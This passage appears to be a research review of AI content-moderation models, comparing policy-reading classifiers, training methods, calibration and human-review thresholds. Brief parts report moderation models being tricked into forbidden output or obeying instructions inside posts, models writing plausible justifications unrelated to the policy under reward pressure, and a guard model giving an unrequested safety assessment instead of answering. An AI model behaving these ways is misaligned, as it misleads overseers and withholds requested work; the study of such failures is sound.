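CoPE is a small set of additional weights for Gemma 2 9B, a general-purpose model from Google. It outputs a single digit in less than a fifth of a second. The table gives F1 scores as percentages. The last column shows the higher score of two fixed-category classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, for areas their categories cover.

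| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed-category classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 73 | 80 |
| Hate speech (Ethos, a public test) | 84 | 84 | 74 | 83 |
| Toxicity | 90 | 75 | 49 | – |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 | 78 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 | 52 |

According to the abstract, accuracy matches or exceeds that of frontier models in seven areas. The tables cover five, and the only frontier model in them is GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was no longer at the frontier when the paper appeared in December 2025. GPT-4o flagged too much content as uncivil (its precision was 64%) but missed 83% of the harassment, so general overcaution can't explain its results.

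CoPE's advantage is largest on the researchers' own tests. On Ethos, the only public test in the table, it tied with GPT-4o and beat a fixed-category classifier by one point. However, Ethos gives each text only one label, so it can't measure whether a model is reading the policy.

The researchers kept some posts and policies out of training, but those policies were variations on the ones CoPE had learned from, written by the same people in the same format. The scores are therefore good evidence that CoPE can apply a new version of a familiar policy, but much weaker evidence that it can apply a policy on a new subject by a different author. They also don't show how much the training helped, because the paper gives no scores for Gemma 2 9B without it. The lead authors have a commercial interest through Zentropi, which is another reason to want independent test results.

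### The same model before and after training

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard from its general-purpose gpt-oss models and released it in two sizes in October 2025. It published scores for both the original and the trained models, so readers can compare them. The training method came from an internal model called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI rewarded for matching human experts' verdicts on policy-labelling tasks.

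In the main test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the model receives several policies with each text. Its answer counts as correct only if the verdict is right under every policy. The other two columns give F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and on ToxicChat.

| Model | Right under every policy | 2022 set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
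| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

Special training clearly improved the scores, adding 13.8 points for the larger gpt-oss model and 11.5 for the smaller. Before it, the larger model scored only 0.4 points higher than the smaller, despite having about six times as many parameters. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies accompanied each text. If errors under different policies are independent, the larger model's rise from 32.5% to 46.3% means between a quarter and a third fewer errors per policy, for any number of policies from two to twenty.

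It is less clear what the models learned. The policies and reference labels in the main test are OpenAI's, and the company doesn't say whether those policies appeared in the models' training. Some of the gain could come from learning how OpenAI's experts decide cases, and some from returning a usable verdict more often, since the gpt-oss models without this training frequently gave no answer when Dong and colleagues tested them. The lead over GPT-5-thinking is also small, at 3.1 points for the larger model and 0.4 for the smaller, and GPT-5-thinking beat both on ToxicChat. When Zhang, He and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard-120b long policies with exceptions, it almost never found every violation.

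The training also made the models easier to trick into saying a phrase that their instructions forbid. In one of OpenAI's tests, the larger model resisted such attempts 78% of the time before training and 73% after, and the smaller model's rate fell from 64% to 51%. The models are not meant for ordinary chat, which is what this test covered, but posts can also contain instructions, and a moderation model that obeys them is easy to evade.

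OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. A large set of labels contains many decisions on close cases that no written policy spells out. Such a classifier may therefore be more accurate when the policy is stable and there are plenty of labelled posts.

### Reinforcement learning at Meta

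Good labels are expensive. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta obtains them. Policy staff label a few hundred examples, then spend about two months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

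In supervised training, the usual method, a model learns to reproduce the correct answer for each example. In the form of reinforcement learning that Meta used, the model writes a group of answers to the same post, and each answer i gets a reward Rᵢ. The training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

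Training makes answers that earn more than the group's average reward more likely and those that earn less than it less likely. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that post.

At first the researchers rewarded little more than a correct verdict. The models' explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, often just a few empty phrases and a label. The final reward therefore had four equally weighted parts: a correct verdict, the required format, an explanation of suitable length, and sound reasoning, which a language model or a person judged against a rubric. In the first of three enforcement tasks, Qwen3 8B had an F1 of 0.49 when only the verdict and format were rewarded. Adding the reward for length left its F1 at 0.49, and using all four rewards raised it to 0.61. The confidence intervals around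 0.49 and 0.61 overlap, but Qwen2.5-VL 7B improved by a similar amount, from 0.47 to 0.60.

With a few hundred examples, reinforcement learning often matched or beat supervised training on tens of thousands. Liu and colleagues reported that it needed at least ten times fewer examples, and 100 times fewer when they also selected which examples to use. They sampled six answers to each of 677 posts and kept the 61 posts on which the answers disagreed. Training on those gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set and 0.79 for posts the model always got right. So few posts were enough because the advantage formula compares the rewards for different answers to the same post, and when the answers all agree, they get the same reward for correctness. A platform can also find the disagreements before anyone has labelled the posts, and then pay experts to label only those posts.

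Removing only the hardest posts, which the model always got wrong, lowered F1 slightly, from 0.87 to 0.86, although Liu and colleagues claim that removing them improves performance. The method needs fewer labels but not less computing. On the first task, at 90% precision, the model found 17% of violations when it wrote eight answers per post in training and 65% when it wrote 64.

The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose more reliably among answers it could already produce. This fits a result on the second task, where reinforcement learning after supervised training raised accuracy from 0.72 to 0.82, while a majority vote over 32 answers from the supervised model reached 0.77 with no further training. Their other measure, whether at least one of many answers is correct, is almost useless here because there are only two possible verdicts, and random guessing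 would nearly always produce the correct one at least once.

These results don't show that the models can apply a new policy, because the researchers didn't test any model under a policy it had not trained on. The three tasks came from Meta's real enforcement work, but each had a separate fixed policy. The explanations also don't show whether a model used the policy. Liu and colleagues found that models under pressure to get the label right wrote plausible justifications that had no basis in the policy.

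### Turning a policy into training data

Another way to save on labels is to have language models generate the training examples. Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2025), in *PAM*, do this for policies on what a chatbot may say. Their system works in seven stages:

1. It divides the policy into separate rules.
2. For each rule, a language model writes instructions for producing users' questions. Some name the rule's subject, and others approach it indirectly, for example by raising traditional foods when the rule concerns allergens.
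3. Several models write questions from these instructions.
4. Another model repairs questions that are unclear or contain blanks, about 2% of the total.
5. Ordinary models write answers that comply with the rule, and "uncensored" models, which rarely refuse, write answers that break it.
6. Three models score each answer from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (full compliance) against a rubric, and the average becomes the label.
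7. A small model with 2 billion parameters learns to predict the scores, with a separate output for each of 17 rules.

The finished filter does not take the policy as input. This makes it very fast, but adding a new rule requires generating new data and training again. The researchers compared it on four rules with four models that do take the policy as input, using conversations that people had labelled. The table gives F1 scores for PAM and two of those four models, all run without written reasoning.

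| Rule | PAM | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | DynaGuard 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for children under 13 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Respects a vegan diet | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Fits regional culture | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Limits on medical advice | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Seconds per item | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.49 |

PAM came first on only two of the four rules, although according to the abstract it outperforms policy-reading models on these tests. It is still a good choice for a platform with a few settled rules, because it achieves similar accuracy in about a hundredth of gpt-oss-safeguard's running time.

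The filter can also reproduce its teacher models' errors. On the cultural rule, human raters' scores correlated at 0.65 with one another, but the three teacher models' average score correlated at only 0.32 with the human scores. The filter trained on that average reached 0.39. On the vegan rule, which the models interpreted as people intended, the filter reached 0.90.

### When one policy replaces another

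A test with images shows most clearly what training on one policy can do. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduced SafeEditBench, which pairs each unsafe image with a copy edited to remove the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled the images under five policies, from L1, which allows every image in the test, to L5, which forbids even a picture of a kiss. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a general-purpose model, under one policy at a time and tested it under all five. The scores are percentages, with accuracy used for L1 and F1 for the other policies.

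| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
| Supervised, on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement, on L1 | 50 | 21 | 35 | 71 | 66 |
| Supervised, on L4 | 63 | 15 | 41 | 74 | 58 |
| Reinforcement, on L4 | 43 | 19 | 39 | 75 | 74 |
| Supervised, on L5 | 41 | 19 | 41 | 73 | 84 |
| Reinforcement, on L5 | 42 | 18 | 38 | 72 | 73 |

After supervised training on L1, the model called every image safe, whatever the policy said. If every training image was safe under L1, the model could match every label without reading the policy. A platform would never train on such data, but a model trained on a permissive forum's decisions could fail in a milder way, by approving abuse on a children's site.

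Piao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning reduces this overfitting. It kept the scores under the other policies almost unchanged, but it also taught the model very little. After reinforcement learning on L1, where "safe" is always right, the model was correct only half the time. The advantage formula probably explains this. If every answer the model samples calls an image unsafe, all the answers are equally wrong and the training has nothing to reinforce. The method is therefore least able to correct a model when its learned sense of harm always outweighs the rule.

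Piao and colleagues describe severe drops on L1 and L2 after supervised training on L5, but the scores fell by only seven points and one point, respectively, while the L5 score rose by 14 points. The L1 percentages fit a test of 118 images, so a seven-point drop is eight images. Reinforcement learning on L5 brought the score on that policy to 73, slightly less than a program would get by flagging every image, since 59% of the images violate it.

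In a separate comparison on the same training data, supervised and reinforcement learning differed more clearly. QwenGuard-7B, a guard model trained with supervision, averaged 33 across the five policies, and the researchers' reinforcement-learning model averaged 46. But Qwen2.5-VL 7B without either kind of training averaged 49, so neither had made the model better at following changing policies. QwenGuard had also lost some of its general ability to follow instructions. When asked how many cars were approaching in a photograph, with the options 0, 1 and 2, it wrote a safety assessment of the street instead of answering.

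### Training on the difference between two policies

The strongest evidence for training with opposing policies comes from *PolicyShiftGuard*, published in July 2026. Its test, PolicyShiftBench, contains 265 images and 28 policies for settings such as family services, medical education and journalism. A medical policy might allow a teaching photograph that shows nudity, while a family policy would block it. Each prompt combines seven policies, one for each category of risk, and the image is unsafe if any of them forbids it.

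Three models recorded what each image showed, such as a real weapon or a medical setting, and fixed rules turned the description most of them agreed on into a verdict under each policy. Because the models only described the images, any built-in notions of harm influenced the labels less than in a test where models judge violations directly. People who judged the items without seeing the labels agreed with them 88 to 90% of the time.

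The training had two stages. In the first, a model learned from prompts in which the order and names of the policies changed at random, so that it couldn't rely on their position. In the second, it saw each image under two sets of policies, one that blocks the image (q⁺) and one that permits it (q⁻). An extra penalty compared the model's scores for "unsafe", s, in the two cases:

penalty = max(0, m − [s(q⁺) − s(q⁻)])

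The penalty is zero only when the image's score under the blocking policy exceeds its score under the permitting policy by at least the margin m. A model that gives the image the same score under both policies always receives the full penalty.

The table shows accuracy and the share of opposing pairs in which both verdicts were right. Policies are familiar if they belong to the families used in the first stage of training, and new otherwise.

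| Model | Familiar: accuracy | Familiar: pairs | New: accuracy | New: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 55% | 10% | 51% | 0% |
| Piao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning model | 56% | 6% | 51% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 43% | 69% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 45% | 78% | 56% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 87% | 79% | 61% | 51% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86% | 74% | 70% | 70% |

PolicyShiftGuard-7B is a trained version of Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which almost never changed its verdict correctly when the policy changed. Training raised the share of pairs judged correctly under new policies from 0% to 70%, a gain far too large to come from memorizing the old policies. But the 7B model's accuracy was 16 points lower on new policies than on familiar ones, and the smaller model's was 26 points lower. Under new policies, Gemini 3 Flash made fewer errors overall than either model but got fewer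 pairs right than the 7B model. This is possible because the pair score covers only opposing verdicts and gives every image and category equal weight, regardless of how many pairs each has.

The opposing pairs helped only when combined with the penalty. The larger model's average F1 was 73% after the first stage. The second stage raised it to 77% with the penalty but lowered it to 59% without it. CoPE learned from opposing labels without any such comparison, so a similar penalty might have improved it.

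The second stage raised the larger model's pair score from 58% to 70% on new policies but lowered it from 83% to 74% on familiar ones. The smaller model's pair score on new policies fell from 52% to 51%. Versions trained to reason before answering did worse in both stages. In the second stage, however, those versions used reinforcement learning instead of the paired penalty, so reasoning may not be why they did worse there.

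### Policies from a different source

New policies by the same author can still share a style, a format and an idea of what a rule looks like. *AdaGuard: An Adaptive Guard Model with User-defined Policies* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test, using policies from another research group. Its model is unrelated to the AdaGuard of Kazemi Rad and colleagues, and it judges the behaviour of AI agents rather than posts.

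The researchers started from Qwen3Guard, a guard model with fixed categories. In some training examples they changed a permission, threshold or exception in the policy but kept the agent's behaviour the same, and in others they changed the behaviour and kept the policy. They also reordered and renamed rules without changing the correct verdict, which should reduce the sensitivity to rule order that Li and colleagues found. The table compares accuracy on their own test, AdaptiveSafety, with accuracy on DynaBench, which DynaGuard's developers wrote.

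| Model | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 59% | 52% |
| AdaGuard 8B | 90% | 77% |
| AdaGuard 0.6B | 83% | 51% |
| DynaGuard 8B | 64% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 83% |

Each specialised 8B model scored higher on its own makers' test and 13 to 16 points lower on the other. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model from late 2025, varied less and beat both on DynaBench. AdaGuard 8B's training still helped it on DynaBench, where Qwen3Guard's 52% is close to guessing. Supervised training on the changed policies and behaviour accounted for most of that gain, bringing accuracy to 75%, and reinforcement learning added two points.

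The smallest AdaGuard learned little beyond the patterns in its training data, scoring 83% on the researchers' own test but no better than chance on DynaBench. *UniGuard* (2026) reports a similar limit for another model of that size. Adding policies from one test's training set raised the model's score on that test from 64.8 to 70.3, but its scores on two others, including DynaBench, improved only slightly. Very small models may be unable to learn policy reading as a general skill, although neither study tried the opposing-score penalty on them.

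How the training policies differ also seems to matter. *Shieldstral* (2026) paired the same content with matching and non-matching policy questions. A model can answer many such questions by recognising the topic, such as seeing that a message about weapons has nothing to do with self-harm, without learning where a platform draws the line within a topic. Majumdar and colleagues note that Shieldstral's training was meant to keep it flexible when policies change, yet it flagged about a third of allowed posts on Bluesky. Llama Guard 4, which learned a single set of categories, also did worse on Bluesky than the related general-purpose model.

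On this evidence, supervised training under one policy is the most likely to replace one fixed habit with another. Reinforcement learning under one policy is safer, largely because it changes the model less, but for the same reason it may leave an unwanted habit in place. Training on the same content under opposing policies has the best record of making verdicts follow the policy's text. That record depends on the policies differing in narrow definitions and exceptions as well as strictness, and on the model not being too small.

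A model's high score on its developer's own policies is a poor guide to how it will apply a platform's policy. DynaGuard was trained on many policies and scores well on DynaBench, but it usually still flagged a conversation after Li and colleagues deleted the only rule the conversation had broken. Before relying on a model, a platform can run the same check on its own policy by deleting one rule at a time and testing the model on posts that broke only that rule, counting how many it still flags.

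## Thresholds, fast first-pass models and referral to human reviewers

Even a model that follows a platform's policy well will make mistakes, so the platform has to decide which verdicts to act on automatically. Many moderation models return a score that is higher when the model rates a violation as more likely or more serious. The platform can use the score to act on the clearest cases and refer the rest to a slower model or a person.

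### Two thresholds and 10,000 posts

A threshold is a score at which the platform's action changes. With one threshold, the platform removes every post that reaches it and leaves the others up. With two, it removes posts that reach the upper threshold, leaves up posts below the lower one, and sends the rest for review.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts violate the policy and a model scores them all from 0 to 1.

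| Score | Violating posts | Allowed posts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 10 | 9,500 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 15 | 300 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 25 | 90 |
| 0.9 or above | 50 | 10 |

With a single threshold at 0.5, the platform wrongly removes 100 posts and misses 25 violations, for a total of 125 errors. With thresholds at 0.2 and 0.9, it automatically removes 60 posts and leaves up 9,510, making 10 errors in each group, and reviewers read the other 430. If the reviewers were always right, the total would be 20 errors. If they misjudged 10% of the posts they read, they would add 43 errors, for a total of 63.

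This works only if the model gives middling scores to the posts it is likely to misjudge. Suppose another 60 players write "you play like trash", which Policy B allows, and the model scores each message at 0.95. The platform removes all 60 without human review, and the errors outside the middle band rise from 20 to 80. The risk is realistic, since GPT-4o tended to repeat the same answer about tweets that had divided annotators 3–2.

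To find confident mistakes, a platform has to check some of the decisions that skip review. In the original example, a person could read all 60 removed posts in an afternoon. The 10 missed violations are much harder to find, because a random sample of 500 from the 9,510 posts left up has a 58% chance of containing none of them.

### What calibration measures

A score is calibrated if it matches how often posts with that score violate the policy, so about 80% of the posts that score 0.8 should be violations. The scores in the table are badly calibrated, because only 25 of the 115 posts that score between 0.5 and 0.9 (22%) violate the policy. A model trained on data in which violations were common could easily produce scores like these on a platform where violations are rare.

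The Brier score measures the average squared difference between the score s and the outcome y, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = average of (s − y)²

A lower Brier score is better, but a low one does not show that a model's scores are useful. If 1% of posts violate the policy, a model that gave every post a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of only 0.0099, but its scores would not help a platform choose which posts to review. Researchers therefore also report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen violating post scores higher than a randomly chosen allowed one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

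A classifier that is well calibrated on one platform may be poorly calibrated on another. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), which introduces a successor to CoPE, states that "there is no such thing as a universal calibration for classifiers" because every platform has a different mix of content. A platform should therefore set its thresholds using a labelled sample of its own posts.

### A severity score for different levels of strictness

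Two platforms may worry about the same kinds of content but disagree about how severe a case must be before they act. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) built FlexGuard, a guard model for this situation. It outputs a risk category and a severity score from 0 to 100. A strict platform acts on scores of 20 or more, a moderate one on 40 or more and a loose one on 60 or more. A platform with some labelled examples can instead try every threshold and keep the one with the highest F1.

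Most public training data records only whether a text is safe or unsafe, so the researchers had a larger language model score each text against a rubric written by experts. They then rescaled the scores to fit the existing labels, from 0 to 40 for safe texts and from 40 to 100 for unsafe ones. A raw score of 70 became 28 for a text labeled safe and 82 for one labeled unsafe. FlexGuard, which is based on Qwen3-8B, learned these scores through supervised training and then reinforcement learning, with a larger reward the closer its score was to the rescaled one.

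The test, FlexBench, contains 2,000 requests to chatbots and 2,000 chatbot replies, all in English. Annotators sorted them into five levels of severity, from benign to extreme. The strict standard allows only benign texts, the moderate standard also allows low severity, and the loose standard allows moderate severity as well. The table gives F1 scores on requests, as percentages. The last row follows from the make-up of the test, in which half the texts are benign and the rest are split equally among the other four levels.

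| Model | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| FlexGuard, fixed thresholds | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 |
| Doubao-1.8 | 78.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

FlexGuard's lead was smaller on replies, where it averaged 80.3 with tuned thresholds, compared with 77.4 for GPT-5. The paper's text gives the lead as 9.64%, but the scores in its table differ by 2.9 points, or 3.7%.

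Qwen3Guard's F1 score falls from 83.0 under the strict standard to 67.1 under the loose one, probably mostly because the share of unsafe texts falls from 50% to 25%. Ding and colleagues cite the drop as evidence that existing models are brittle when strictness changes. But F1 falls with the share of unsafe texts even if a model's error rates stay the same. A model that misjudged 17% of safe texts and 17% of unsafe ones under both standards would score 83 under the strict standard and 71 under the loose one. FlexGuard still has an advantage after this correction, because the same calculation predicts a score of about 72 under the loose standard and it scored 78.3.

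Tuning a threshold to maximise F1 can also produce a useless moderator. WildGuard, one of the guard models in the comparison, had an F1 of 66.67 on replies under the strict standard and 54.55 under the moderate one, the same scores a program would get by flagging everything.

A severity threshold also cannot replace reading a policy. Revealing the end of a game is harmless under FlexGuard's rubric, so no sensible threshold would enforce Xbox's rule against it. Policy B permits some nasty insults about a player's skill but forbids milder ones about age, and no threshold on a single severity scale can separate the two. FlexGuard suits platforms that agree on what counts as harm but tolerate different amounts of it.

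### Fast decision models

A decision model scores a set of predefined answers instead of writing text. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) gives the example of a customer who writes to demand a refund. The company needs to know only which team should handle the message, how urgent it is and whether it asks for a refund. Decision models attracted wide attention after TypeSafe AI released one named Jev in September 2026.

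Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested Jev and an open-source alternative, Laya. "System One" is another name for this type of model, after the psychological term for fast, intuitive judgement. Both models can choose an answer from a list, estimate the probability that a statement is true, or place a text on a scale. To apply a policy, they choose from a list of its rules and "No rules broken". The researchers could also give them the five most similar past posts and the decisions on those posts.

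One of the tests, PluRule, uses comments from Reddit communities, and half of the comments break a rule. A verdict counts as correct only if the model names the right rule or correctly finds no violation. The scores are percentages.

| Model | All comments | Violating comments | Allowed comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "No rules broken" | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 55.0 | 40.9 | 69.2 |
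| Jev, all rules | 48.4 | 35.3 | 61.4 |
| Jev, all rules and past decisions | 53.6 | 43.9 | 63.2 |
| Jev, past decisions only | 58.3 | 26.5 | 90.0 |
| Laya, all rules and past decisions | 37.1 | 6.3 | 67.9 |

With the rules alone, Jev did slightly worse than a program that never moderates anything, and GPT-5.2 did only five points better than that program. The researchers gave Jev a shortened input here so that they could compare it with Laya. Given the full input, Jev scored 52.0% with the rules alone and 56.4% with the rules and past decisions.

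The 58.3% in the table is misleading. In that condition, Jev could choose only from rules broken in the five past cases, so the right answer was often missing from its list. It did well on allowed comments but found the right rule for only about a quarter of the violating ones. In the fairer comparison, Jev had all the rules, and adding past decisions raised its score by 5.2 points. GPT-5.2 did not receive those decisions, so Jev's similar score does not show that it judges comments as well as the larger model.

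Past decisions also helped on Bluesky posts from ModerationBench, in which Mazzoni and Failla replaced the pictures with written descriptions. Jev, which received no policy, classified 84.0% of the posts correctly. When it also saw five similar posts with their labels, this rose to 86.7%, and precision and recall both improved. Similar examples had backfired in Majumdar and colleagues' experiment, where every example of an allowed post came from a verified organisation. Jev's examples probably helped because they could include ordinary posts that the annotators had allowed. They also had the test's own careful labels, which would be more reliable than a platform's past decisions.

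### How far to trust a confident decision

Jev reports a confidence value with each choice, so a platform could act on the confident decisions and refer the others to human reviewers. The table shows what would happen with a threshold of 0.8. Jev had access to past decisions in every test.

| Test | All decisions: share correct | Share with confidence of 0.8 or more | Confident decisions: share correct |
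|---|---|---|---|
| ModerationBench (Bluesky posts) | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% |
| OLID (offensive tweets) | 73.5% | 54.6% | 85.5% |
| HateModerate (Facebook's rules) | 51.0% | 35.5% | 75.8% |
| HateXplain (offensive posts) | 66.1% | 48.3% | 74.9% |
| PluRule (Reddit rules) | 53.6% | 41.0% | 67.6% |

If Jev's confidence were calibrated, at least 80% of the confident decisions would be correct in every test. Accuracy was well above that on Bluesky posts, but almost a third of the confident decisions on Reddit comments were wrong. A platform that chose its threshold using the Bluesky results and then applied it to community rules would act on far more mistakes than it expected.

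Jev's Bluesky result is good enough to be useful. Of the 3,689 posts, Jev would decide about 2,650 alone and get 150 of them wrong. Reviewers would receive the other 1,040, about 340 of which Jev had misjudged, so they would see 69% of the errors by reading 28% of the posts. Laya's confidence was no help on the same posts, since its confident decisions were correct 63.4% of the time, slightly less often than its decisions overall.

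### PolicyLM and the cost of speed

Mazzoni and Failla did not measure speed or cost, so the evidence on both comes mainly from companies that sell these models. PolicyLM-1.7B, which the moderation company Musubi released in October 2026, reads a platform's policy and returns a score from 0 to 1 for each of several categories. Сизов (2026) reports in *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту* that the model takes less than 50 milliseconds per message and costs about as much as an ordinary classifier. Fatehkia and colleagues measured about one second per item for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, though probably on different hardware.

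Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) say in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* that this speed lets platforms enforce custom rules in live chat, where models that write out an answer are too slow. The announcement comes from Musubi and ROOST, a charity that distributes safety tools.

Musubi's documentation for a smaller version, reproduced in Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B*, warns that the model's verdicts depend mostly on the content, not on a close reading of each clause, so changing one rule does not reliably change the verdict. If a game's operator deleted Policy B's permission for insults about play, the model might well still allow them. The policy and the post must also fit into 2,048 tokens, which is too few for even Bluesky's relatively short policy. The larger version may be better on both points.

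The same documentation shows why a platform should not treat a raw score as a probability. Under a custom policy, PolicyLM-1B flags a post by default when its highest category score reaches 0.115. A setting designed to reduce false positives raises the threshold to 0.435. A platform that assumed a cut-off of 0.5 would miss many violations. Musubi describes the model's role as "Triage, not authority" and advises platforms to send its flags to review and to involve a person or a stronger model in bans and takedowns.

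Zentropi says that CoPE-B-S1 answers questions about many policies in one pass, and that its software processes a long policy once and reuses the result for later posts. According to Zentropi, when an ordinary language model answers several questions in one prompt, its verdict on one policy can influence its verdict on another, so the company trained CoPE-B-S1 to keep the answers independent. The model scored 0.766 on Zentropi's own test of whether verdicts follow the policy, up from 0.634 for its predecessor. Zentropi still suggests rerunning low-confidence decisions one at a time before a platform takes sensitive action.

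### Passing posts from a small model to a larger one

A platform can use a fast model to filter out obvious cases and a slower one to judge the rest. DoorDash, a delivery company, does this for millions of chat messages a day, using fast internal models for the first step and a language model to score the nuanced cases. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes how this design replaced a costly system that relied only on language models.

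OpenAI described a similar practice when it released gpt-oss-safeguard. Small, fast classifiers select the content that OpenAI's reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, examines. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs in the background, so the user does not have to wait and OpenAI can still step in later.

Checking ten months of Bluesky posts with Gemini would cost about $12 million. If a first-pass model cost a twentieth as much per post and passed 5% of the posts on to Gemini, each stage would cost about $600,000, which would cut the total to about $1.2 million.

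The larger model cannot catch violations that the first model does not forward. If the first model forwards 90% of violations and the larger model catches 90% of those, the system catches only 81%. The first model therefore needs a low threshold for forwarding posts, even though it will then forward many harmless ones. It also needs to follow the policy at least roughly. If the policy bans spoilers, for example, a small model that recognises only common kinds of harm would not forward messages that reveal the end of a game, so the larger model could not apply the rule.

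### What human reviewers can add

Human reviewers can look up information that the model did not receive, such as the rest of a conversation or how the platform decided an earlier case, and they can explain their decision to a user. They also seem to make fewer mistakes than models on difficult posts. ModerationBench's annotators made fewer mistakes on posts that resembled moderated ones, though that comparison favoured the annotators.

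The volume of posts limits the share that people can review. FlexBench's annotators labelled about 25 texts an hour from scratch and about 90 when they checked labels proposed by a language model. Bluesky's users wrote roughly 3.7 million posts a day in 2025. If 4.3% of these went to review, as in the example with two thresholds, a platform would need about 220 people working eight hours a day at the faster rate, or 800 at the slower one. These are rough estimates, because judging a post against a long policy could take more or less time than rating a chatbot's reply.

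Reviewers are also likely to disagree about the posts a platform sends them, as ModerationBench's annotators often disagreed when two models had given different verdicts. A second reviewer would reveal these disagreements but double the work, and someone would still have to settle them.

In the example, a single threshold at 0.5 would misjudge 105 of the 430 posts in the middle band, or 24%. Human review therefore reduces errors only if reviewers misjudge fewer than 24% of those posts. Careful reviewers with a clear policy would probably achieve that, but tired reviewers with a vague one might not.

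Reviewers who see the model's verdict may accept it without thinking. Suppose they would misjudge 10% of the middle band on their own, but accept the verdict this way in half of the cases. Their error rate would rise to about 17%, and review would lose half its benefit. This is a reasonable worry because some of the jump from 25 to 90 texts an hour could come from less careful reading.

FlexBench could have provided evidence on this point by comparing labels that people made with and without a model's proposals. Ding and colleagues report that the model and the annotators agreed on 69.9% of requests and 63.2% of replies when annotators checked its proposals, and they give the same percentages for a sample that people labelled from scratch. The two sets of figures are probably one measurement reported twice, so they don't show whether the proposals influenced anyone. A platform can test its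 own reviewers by hiding the model's verdict on some posts and comparing their decisions with and without it.

### Demands for outside scrutiny

Outsiders know little about how large platforms divide decisions between models and people. On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, opened an inquiry into the use of language models in content moderation. It asked the public how platforms should route content and escalate cases to human reviewers, how they should test and audit the models, and what they should tell users about appeals. The Board had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and plans to publish guidance for the whole industry.

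The Board sees benefits in the technology, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material. It also warns of bias, invented facts and trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language. It has called for independent oversight and more data on performance while Meta makes the change. CyberWell adds in its submission that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with large audiences that repeatedly spread hatred. A score for a single post would not reveal such a pattern.

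The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, argued in 2020 that automated moderation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. By July 2026, York and McSherry had accepted that it was permanent and demanded that accountability keep up with it. Appeals matter especially in a system with two thresholds, because a post that the model removes with high confidence skips human review, and an appeal may be the author's only way to reach a person. Appeals don't help with violations that the model leaves up with high confidence, which a platform can find only through users' reports or its own checks.
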